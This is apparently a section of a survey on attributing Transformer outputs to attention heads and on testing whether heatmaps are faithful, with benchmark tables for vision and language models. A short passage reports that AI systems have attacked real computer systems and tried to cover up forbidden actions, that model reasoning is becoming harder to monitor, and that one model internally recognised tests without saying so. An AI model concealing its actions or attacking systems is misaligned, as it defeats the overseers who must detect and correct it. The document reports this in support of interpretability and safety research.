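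They also examined the earlier heads that copied "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". These heads' attention scores came mostly from a first name on the query side and a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. In an attention map, they would look like simple previous-token heads. But the analysis didn't include position, so it can't show how much these heads also depended on the two words being adjacent.

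It can matter which head attends to a word. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and when asked whether one is red, it answers "No". In both cases, heads attend from the colour to "banana", but one set of heads does this when the colour fits and a different set when it doesn't. A map averaged over heads could look much the same for both questions.

Kamath and colleagues turned down "yellow" and added "red" on the query side of these heads. The first set attended less to "banana" and the second set more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

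### What the feature pairs leave unexplained

The decomposition explains a score rather than an attention weight. Softmax computes each weight from all the scores in the row, so a token can receive a large weight because the other tokens have low scores. The method can calculate the negative terms for those tokens, but someone still has to find the important ones by hand.

The error terms can also contain the crucial part of the explanation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active on "1945". Moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because the error terms contained the inputs from other tokens. The method also relies on people to label the features, and a head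 may play a different role in other prompts.

Researchers have since used the approach to study looser kinds of matching. A 2026 Anthropic article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that links "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head matches identical tokens, but this one matches the vowel sound at the end of the line.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions in the query-key space of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. These sets represent categories of meaning and binding, the information that links items that belong together. Its method can calculate how much each set contributes to an attention score. For readers who want to try this kind of analysis, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.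 The graphs are based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

### Attributing an output to heads and neurons

Researchers have to find the heads that matter for a particular output before studying any of them in detail. Direct logit attribution scores each head by taking the dot product of the vector the head adds at the last position and the output vector of the predicted word. This is fast, but it ignores what later layers do with the head's output. In the sequence A B C A, for example, the previous-token head writes "preceded by A" at B. This contribution is crucial, but its direct score is zero because it affects the last position only through the induction head.

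Swapping activations captures such indirect effects but needs a separate run for each component. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) estimate these effects for all heads and neurons with one forward and one backward pass. LTP starts with the output vector of the predicted word and carries it backward through the network. At each component, this gives the direction that would raise the word's score. The component's attribution is the dot product of this direction and the component's output.

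LTP uses AttnLRP's approximation of softmax and, at every head, divides the signal among the query, key and value paths with weights that sum to 1. Like AttnLRP, it can therefore credit a token that influenced where the head attended, but LTP's attributions don't add up exactly to the output.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores for input tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the probability of the correct next token when they kept only the highest-ranked tokens with its probability when they removed only those tokens. The table gives the difference in percentage points, and higher is better.

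| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over the model | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP is well ahead on factual statements and film reviews. On questions about a passage, plain averaged attention comes within three points of it, perhaps because the answer is in one place and many heads attend there. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the method LTP most resembles. Removing tokens tests only the token scores, not how well LTP ranks heads.

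### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

The team behind the feature-pair method had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

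Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activations directly, because reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also notes that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was considering when it acted.

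Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an internal vector in words and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but this doesn't guarantee that the description is faithful. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test although its output didn't mention this, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. Finding the tokens and heads that led to such a representation still requires tracing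 or intervention.

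## Checking whether a heatmap is faithful

Different methods often give different heatmaps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They can't all be accurate, so anyone who relies on a heatmap needs to test it. Five checks catch different errors:

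1. Explain a second class and see whether the heatmap changes.
2. Replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the heatmap changes.
3. Remove inputs in the order the heatmap ranks them, then in the reverse order, and compare both results with random orders.
4. Compare the scores with leave-one-out scores.
5. Check whether inputs with positive scores raise the output.

The first two checks need only a few images and can rule out a method early. The other three compare the scores with the model's behaviour and need many more runs.

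### Change the target class

One test is to make a heatmap for each class in a picture with two objects, such as a cat and a dog. For a language model, the equivalent is to explain two candidate words at the same position. A method fails if the two maps are identical. Raw attention and rollout always fail because their maps don't depend on which class or word is being explained.

Comparing the scores before rescaling them keeps differences in strength visible. *T-TAME* (2024), which trains a small additional network to produce heatmaps, gives an example with two dogs of different classes. On a ViT, its heatmap highlighted both dogs for either class, and only the intensity changed. On convolutional networks, the dog of the other class counted against the class being explained.

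The ViT result may not be an error. Fur and ears are evidence for many breeds, so a model may use both dogs for both classes. Two classes with little in common make a clearer test. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, because multiplying any map by a class-specific one gives a result that changes with the class, even if both maps are wrong.

### Randomize the weights

A heatmap that explains what a model learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a convolutional network. They re-initialized the network block by block from output to input, in 17 steps, and compared each new heatmap with the original.

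Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no model. Such a map is useless for finding faults in a model because it would look almost the same if the model had learned nothing.

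Integrated gradients show why heatmaps need to be compared numerically. After the weights in several blocks were randomized, the bird was still visible in the heatmap, and the rank correlation between its absolute scores and the original ones stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's outline remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

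Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared the resulting heatmaps with those of normally trained networks. This tests whether a heatmap depends on the relation between pictures and labels. The test requires training a second model, so it is rarely practical for a large Transformer.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the weight test on ViT-B/16 with 565 photographs. The table gives the rank correlation between absolute scores before and after randomization. Values near zero mean the ranking changed completely.

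| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | −0.003 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | −0.009 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 |
| Attention rollout | 0.120 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 |
| Relevance combined with attention gradients | −0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.272 |
| LRP with separate rules for positive and negative contributions | 0.454 |

The last method clearly retains too much. The figures for attention-based methods are harder to judge, because the test did not randomize the weights that produce queries, keys and values, the position vectors, or the normalization layers. The attention maps still changed because their inputs did, but the test randomized only part of what determines them.

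The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, randomized a small ViT for medical images and compared 28 pairs of heatmaps per method. For a gradient-based version of rollout, the cosine similarity was 1.000, which looks like a complete failure of the method. But the rank correlation was −0.130, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 14%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two nearly flat maps. For example, the scores (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 but opposite rankings.

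### What randomization can't show

A heatmap of pure noise passes the randomization test, because two independent noise maps are uncorrelated. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for a common measure of image similarity. They argue that the test therefore favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. One safeguard is to add a little noise to the image and recompute the heatmap on the unchanged model. A useful map should stay similar when the image is perturbed this way and change only when the weights change.

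A faithful map may also stay similar after randomization. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random classifier on top of them can respond to it either, so the lake should remain dark in the map. In a ResNet, whose skip connections work like a Transformer's residual connections, randomizing one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map shouldn't change much either. This is a reason to randomize all of a Transformer's blocks rather than one.

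The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and even guided backpropagation passed the check on them. When a picture contains a single object, heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because nothing else is there.

Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than plain gradients in tests that covered parts of the image, although plain gradients do better when the model's weights are randomized. Randomizing the weights can therefore identify a method whose heatmaps don't depend on the model, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

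### Remove patches in both orders

Suppose a picture has four patches, showing a zebra's head, its body, some sky and a horse. With no patches, the model gives "zebra" a probability of 0.15. The head adds 0.5, the body adds 0.3, the sky adds nothing and the horse subtracts 0.1, so the full picture gets 0.85. One heatmap ranks the patches head, body, sky, horse, and another ranks them horse, head, sky, body.

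| Patches removed | First heatmap | Second heatmap | Average over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| Area, most relevant first (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Area, least relevant first (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The area under each curve counts the first and last values by half:

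$$\frac{0.85/2 + 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15/2}{4} = 0.24$$

The first heatmap beats the random average in both orders, while the second does worse than random in both. An area means little without this average for comparison. The average should come from many random orders, since the areas for single orders in this example range from 0.24 to 0.76.

Here the patches' contributions add up, so the two areas for a ranking always sum to 1 and the second removal order adds no information. Patches in real images interact. If either the head or the body is enough to recognize a zebra, removing the head first changes little, even though the head is sufficient evidence. Many papers replace the least-relevant-first test with insertion, which produces the same images in reverse order if both tests remove patches in the same way.

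A heatmap can beat random scores on deletion but not on insertion, so reporting only deletion can hide a failure. Angelakis tested the heatmaps built into the small medical ViT. Random scores gave an area of 0.376 on both tests, and the heatmaps did better on deletion (0.339) but worse on insertion (0.364).

A masking test also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 produce the same curve as 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29, though a reader would draw very different conclusions from the two heatmaps.

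### How masking distorts the result

A masking test should measure the effect of removing content, but the model also reacts to whatever replaces it. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so testers fill the gap with black, grey, noise or a blurred copy of the original. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out 16 × 16 patches and found that ResNet-50 often classified the pattern of squares instead of the rest of the picture. When half of each picture was black, its answers shifted towards a few classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton".

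In the four-patch example, suppose that any black patch makes the model predict "crossword puzzle" and lowers the probability of "zebra" to 0.05. Every ranking then gets an area of 0.15, so the test no longer distinguishes a good heatmap from a bad one, even though 0.15 is a better score than the 0.24 that the correct ranking gets under clean removal.

Jain and colleagues evaluated LIME, which scores image regions by switching random subsets of them off and fitting a linear model to the predictions. They removed the patches ranked highest by each of four maps: the model's own LIME map, one from a second copy trained with a different random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random map. On ResNet-50, the prediction changed about equally often whichever map they used. On a small ViT, where they removed patches by dropping tokens, the model's own map changed the prediction most often,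 followed by the map from the second copy. Maps from other models are a useful control because they can highlight the object without reflecting the model being tested.

To drop tokens from a ViT, one computes the patch embeddings, adds the position vectors, deletes the rows of the removed patches, and runs the network on the rest. Dropping 50 of 196 patches leaves 146 patch tokens and [CLS]. The position vectors must be added before the rows are deleted, or the remaining patches would receive the wrong positions.

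A grey patch, by contrast, is still a token. It has a key and a value vector, other tokens attend to it, and its colour may affect the model's output. Blocking attention to a token in every layer and head has the same effect on the other tokens as dropping it. Blocking it only in the last layer doesn't, because earlier layers have already spread the token's content to the others.

Dropping patches works well on standard ViTs. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the ViT's predictions stayed spread over many classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining with half of the patches missing made a large difference for the ResNet but little for the ViT, which suggests that missing tokens have little effect on it. Dropping patches still isn't neutral, because the remaining attention weights readjust and a background patch may hold information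 about the whole picture.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that replacing pixels with a fixed value can also leave behind information about what they showed. If a heatmap follows a zebra's outline exactly, greying its top-ranked pixels leaves a zebra-shaped silhouette. Removing random pixels scatters small holes across the image, which can disrupt a model's prediction more than a single connected gap, so a good ranking may appear worse than a random one.

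The size of the removed pieces matters for similar reasons. In a 224 × 224 picture, 1% of the pixels is about 500. Removing that many scattered pixels can affect every token while leaving the picture easy to recognize, whereas the same area in one place amounts to two whole patches. Very small pieces often have no effect alone, while large pieces mix relevant and irrelevant content. For a ViT, the model's patches are the natural unit to remove, and a pixel-level heatmap has to be averaged within each patch first.

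### An evaluation on breast MRI

The choice of mask can largely determine what an evaluation finds. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heatmap methods on a model that classifies breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The model uses a ViT to process the slices of each scan and a second Transformer to combine the results. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the model's confidence curve.

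They repeated the deletion test with four kinds of mask. The black and white masks used values far outside the range found in the scans, the minimum-intensity mask used the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking removed the patch from the attention computation. The table shows some of the results (lower is better). HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations by gradients at each location instead of averaging the gradients first.

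| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method is only 0.009 ahead of a random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly behind random. With attention masking, the best method's lead over random grows to 0.176. The top two methods also swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the larger lead over random is the firmer finding.

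All the values for black masks are close to 1/3. A model that gave every masked scan the same three probabilities would average exactly 1/3 over the three true classes. The black patches may therefore have removed the scan's influence almost immediately, wherever they were placed.

The study also shows how a comparison can favour class-specific methods. A deletion test tracks the confidence in one class, and Grad-CAM makes its map for that class, while raw attention can't. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention (0.407) and rollout (0.413).

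They conclude that class-specific methods do better partly because they have the class information. That is plausible, but taking absolute gradients also discards the difference between evidence for and against a class, so we can't attribute the whole drop to averaging. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the results may not carry over to a stronger model.

### Compare with leave-one-out scores

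Masking tests remove patches cumulatively, so a poor area under the curve doesn't show which of a heatmap's scores are wrong. Removing one patch at a time can identify them. In the four-patch example, the resulting leave-one-out scores are 0.5 for the head, 0.3 for the body, 0 for the sky and −0.1 for the horse. Their rank correlation is 1 with the first heatmap and −0.4 with the second, which differs from them most on the horse.

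A correlation near zero between a heatmap's scores and the effect of covering each patch is a warning sign, but it is common. When Angelakis tested the medical ViT by covering one patch at a time, gradient attention rollout had the highest correlation, at 0.196. Grad-CAM reached 0.109, rollout 0.047 and integrated gradients 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random scores.

These figures don't prove that the heatmaps were wrong, because leave-one-out scores underrate evidence that appears in several places, as in the comparison with relevance propagation. In the deletion test, the single-patch effects ranked patches worse than gradient attention rollout did, with an area of 0.302 against 0.279. When the correlation is low, removing pairs or groups of neighbouring patches helps to tell a redundant patch from a wrongly scored one.

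### Check the signs

Readers usually take a highlighted word or patch as a reason for the answer. The second heatmap above ranks the horse first, but removing the horse raises the probability of "zebra" from 0.85 to 0.95. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this error. It takes the input x* with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction ŷ:

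$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{violation if } w(x^*)\cdot \Delta C < 0$$

Here w(x*) is the score. For the horse, w is positive and ΔC is −0.1, so the second heatmap fails the test. The first heatmap passes because removing the head lowers the probability by 0.5.

Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets covering six tasks, including sentiment analysis and visual question answering. They removed tokens in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, or replacing them with a mask token or zero vector) and averaged the results. The simpler models were LSTMs, convolutional networks and visual question answering models with an attention layer, and the Transformers were VisualBERT and LXMERT.

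| Method | Violations, simpler models | Violations, Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4% |
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Relevance combined with attention gradients | – | 26.5% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 21.2% |

In the Transformers, the token with the most attention lowered the model's confidence almost as often as a randomly chosen token did. In a fifth of cases, even the best method highlighted a token that lowered confidence.

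The paper attributes raw attention's poor results largely to its lack of negative scores, but the paper's ablation suggests that choosing the right token matters at least as much. On Yelp reviews, multiplying attention by its gradient reduced violations from 31% to 2%. Multiplying by the gradient's absolute value, which still gives no negative scores, reduced them to 15%, and multiplying by its sign alone reduced them to 16%. On news articles, the absolute value did better than the sign, with 7% violations against 18%. Gradient-weighted attention also has no negative scores, and it had the fewest violations on Transformers.

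Ordinary masking measures can miss these errors. When Liu and colleagues grouped examples by how often they violated the test, scores on the other measures had almost the same distribution in every group. Those measures average over the top 5–50% of tokens or more, so one wrong token at the top makes little difference. A common form of the leave-one-out comparison also uses absolute values, which removes the signs.

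The test covers only one token per example and counts a change of −0.0001 as much as one of −0.5. A better test would also check the token with the strongest negative score and ignore changes no larger than those from removing random tokens. It should also measure the same output that the heatmap explains, because an input can raise a class's score before softmax and still lower its probability.

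### Agreement with human-marked regions

None of the five checks measures whether a heatmap covers the object or words that people consider important. Such overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the human judgment doesn't depend on the model. A radiologist's outline of a tumour, for example, is the same for every model.

A heatmap can look right without involving a model. Adebayo and colleagues note that an edge detector may highlight features that seem relevant to the predicted class. In the breast MRI study, most class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant scans, but their deletion results differed considerably.

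Tuning a method so that its heatmap overlaps more with the object can make it less faithful. In experiments on ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* chose settings for its own method that put 71% of the attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 64% for AttnLRP. But AttnLRP did better when the top-ranked pixels were removed (6.43 against 7.48, where lower is better).

Regions marked by people can show whether a heatmap is faithful only if the experimenter controls what information the model can use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images that contained both a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. If the digit carries no information about the shape, a model that names shapes accurately must be using the shape, so a heatmap that highlights the digit instead is wrong.

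## Choosing a method for the architecture

A heatmap method that works on one model can fail on another, because each method relies on particular parts of the network. Grad-CAM needs a grid of features that affect the class score, and attention rollout needs attention maps that can be multiplied from layer to layer, but many newer image models lack one or both.

### Thirteen methods on eight models

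In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. They used two measures of how well each heatmap located the object.

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's brightest pixel, which counts as a hit if it lies inside a box drawn around the object. The average box covers 59% of the picture, and a randomly chosen point scored 0.61. The exact-mask score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the object's outline. The average object fills 18% of the picture, so a uniform map scores about 0.18. If a map's brightest pixel is on the zebra but 60% of its total is on the grass, it gets a hit in the pointing game and an exact-mask score of 0.4.

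The table shows Grad-CAM next to VarGrad, which resembles SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

| Model | How it mixes information | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, exact mask | VarGrad, exact mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all tokens | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within small windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
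| PVT-v2 | Attention to a pooled set of keys and values | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks, then across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and Transformer layers | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM has perfect pointing scores, but about half of each map lies outside the object's exact mask. Nishankar and colleagues scored six gradient and CAM methods against exact masks, and none exceeded 0.60 on any model. They didn't compute these scores for rollout, AttnLRP or the methods that cover parts of the image.

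### Do rankings carry over?

A method's pointing-game rank on one model only weakly predicts its rank on another. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. But the pointing game exaggerates the disagreement. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so a difference of a few hundredths can move a method several places.

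When the six methods are ranked by exact-mask score, their ranking on ResNet-50 has a correlation of 0.82 to 0.97 with their rankings on ViT-B/16, Swin, PVT, MaxViT and MobileViT, but about −0.1 with those on both EfficientViT models. Six methods are too few for precise correlations, but the methods that locate objects on a convolutional network seem to do so on all of these Transformers except EfficientViT.

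Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to linear attention, which lets every location draw on the whole image. In 20 pictures, EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across locations as Swin's did. Linear attention can't be the full explanation, because tokens in ViT-B/16 also draw on the whole image, and Grad-CAM did well there. The choice of layer may matter more. Nishankar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to EfficientViT's final feature map, but on ViT-B/16 they used the normalized tokens entering the last block, before its attention step mixes them again. They didn't search for a better layer, so Grad-CAM might work at an earlier layer of EfficientViT.

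The models also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

### Why the most stable map can be the least useful

The benchmark also measured how much a heatmap changes when the picture changes slightly. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap over three slightly altered copies of the picture, relative to the original heatmap. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

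| Method | Max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) | Pointing game (chance is 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.176 | 0.49 |

Rollout is the most stable method, but it locates objects hardly better than chance. It doesn't use the class score, so the gradient fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages out can't affect it, and its maps are nearly flat. A method that drew the same bright dot in the middle of every picture would have a perfect max-sensitivity of 0. It would probably also beat chance in the pointing game, because the objects are usually near the centre.

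Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of gradients with weights calculated by dividing one combination of higher derivatives by another. When all tokens interact, the denominator can come close to zero, making the weights very large. In a second run on 100 pictures, its median sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but it reached 523 on one picture. On MaxViT, it gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 pictures. On Swin, where tokens interact only within windows, it was as stable as Grad-CAM.

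The figure for ordinary Grad-CAM is less certain. Its mean sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the first run but 0.27 in the second, which used a different implementation.

The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness. Its main test changed 224 pixels at a time, less than 0.5% of the picture, and correlated the heatmap's scores for those pixels with the change in the output. Average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). Changing so few pixels probably affects the output too little to distinguish the methods. The researchers also took the absolute value of every heatmap before the test, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it.

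### When rollout beats Grad-CAM

Jia, Zhao and Li reached a very different result in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. Rollout clearly beat Grad-CAM in a deletion test on ViT-Tiny, a small Vision Transformer they trained to sort maps of silicon wafers by their pattern of defective chips. They also fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-Tiny to tell good products from defective ones in MVTec AD, a set of product photographs. The table gives both models' deletion scores (lower is better).

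| Method on ViT-Tiny | Wafer maps | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random ranking | 0.480 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |

The three methods tested on both datasets rank in the same order on each, but the ranking of model and method pairs reversed. On wafer maps, ViT-Tiny with rollout did better than Swin, ResNet-18 and DenseNet with Grad-CAM, which scored 0.440 to 0.544. On the photographs, ViT-Tiny with rollout did worst, and ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM did best at 0.413. Jia, Zhao and Li didn't report Grad-CAM on the Transformer for the photographs, so the study doesn't show that Grad-CAM would have beaten rollout on the same model.

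The choice of tensor probably explains most of Grad-CAM's failure on the wafer maps. The researchers applied it to the last encoder layer, where a ViT that classifies from [CLS] has zero gradients at the patches, and their published example is blank. A blank map ranks the pixels arbitrarily, which is consistent with Grad-CAM's near-random score. The researchers interpret the gap between Grad-CAM and rollout as evidence that rollout better reflects how the model decides, but a fair comparison would have used the tokens entering the last attention step, as Nishankar and colleagues did.

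Grad-CAM also did little better than random on the other wafer models, probably because of low resolution. The wafer maps have only 64 × 64 pixels, so Swin's final grid has four cells, too few to show a ring or a scratch. ViT-Tiny splits the same image into 256 patches.

The two studies also measured different things, and Eshghi and colleagues warn against comparing scores from incompatible measures. Grad-CAM's pointing score of 0.93 measures how well it locates the object, while a deletion score measures the effect of removing pixels. On the product photographs, for example, rollout's map overlapped most with the actual defects (0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for the other models) but had the worst deletion score.

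As in the breast MRI study, the deletion scores also depended on what replaced the pixels. On wafer maps, the background value is zero, so setting pixels to zero removes the defect cleanly. When Jia, Zhao and Li blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score on ViT-Tiny rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM had the best score, 0.559. Blurring a compact cluster of defects can leave part of it visible. On the photographs, a blanked-out region may itself look like damage and keep the model's answer at "defective". Without a random ranking for the photographs, it is hard to tell whether any of their scores are good.

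### Why deletion scores don't compare across models

Models also lose confidence at different rates as patches are removed, whichever heatmap is used to order the removal. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided images into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets that kept at least 90% of the model's original confidence. They then removed patches from these sets and counted how many of the smaller sets kept at least half of the original confidence.

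| Model | Patches in a smallest set | Smaller sets that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.3 | 297 |
| DeiT-S, a small ViT | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 5.8 | 468 |
| Swin-T | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network | 6.1 | 5,360 |

Few partial sets of patches are enough for ResNet-50 to recognize an image, while Swin-T's confidence often declines gradually as patches are removed. Equally good heatmaps could therefore get different deletion scores on the two models. ConvNeXt behaves more like a Transformer here and the distilled DeiT more like ResNet-50, so the difference isn't simply between convolution and attention. Jiang, Khorram and Li found that the type of normalization mattered most. These differences are another reason to compare a heatmap's deletion score with that of a random ranking on the same model.

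### Windowed, pooled and linear attention

Of the eight models in the benchmark, only ViT-B/16 has scores for rollout and AttnLRP. Rollout assumes that every layer has a square attention map over the same tokens and that one row, usually the [CLS] row, leads to the prediction. The newer designs break these assumptions in different ways.

**Windowed attention.** Swin computes a separate attention map for each window and merges neighbouring tokens between stages. For a 224 × 224 image, it starts with 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens and ends with 7 × 7 = 49. Maps from different stages cover different sets of tokens, so they can't be combined directly, and there is no [CLS] row to read at the end. One could place the window maps in a large matrix, with zeros between tokens in different windows, and add a matrix for each merging step. But merging joins the vectors of four tokens and multiplies the result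 by learned weights, so giving each token a quarter of the credit would be a guess. *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) describes an attempt to adapt gradient-weighted attention to Swin, where a simple way of combining the layers put all the attention in the four corners of the image.

PVT pools its keys and values into a smaller grid before computing attention. With 3,136 queries and 49 pooled keys, the attention map has one row per query and one column per key, so each column stands for a whole region of the image. Tracing the weights back to single patches requires a rule for dividing each region's weight among its patches.

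**Linear attention.** To avoid computing a weight for every pair of tokens, linear attention replaces softmax with a function φ applied to queries and keys separately. The output for token i is

$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)\sum_j \phi(k_j)^\top v_j}{\phi(q_i)\sum_j \phi(k_j)^\top}$$

The model computes both sums once and reuses them for every query, so it never forms an attention map. Multiplying out the formula recovers the weights it implies:

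$$A_{ij} = \frac{\phi(q_i)\,\phi(k_j)^\top}{\sum_m \phi(q_i)\,\phi(k_m)^\top}$$

If φ never outputs negative numbers, these weights are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, as in ordinary attention. Rollout could multiply them, but the result would leave out any convolutions that also move information between locations.

AttnLRP has rules for softmax and matrix products, which windowed and pooled attention still use, so much of the difficulty in applying it lies in the software. The released toolbox supports none of these designs and falls back on generic rules. Nishankar and colleagues left those results out because a poor score could have come from the wrong rules. Linear attention has no softmax, so AttnLRP would need new rules for the division above. DynamicLRP, which has rules for individual operations, might supply some of the missing rules.

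### Attention maps for models without attention

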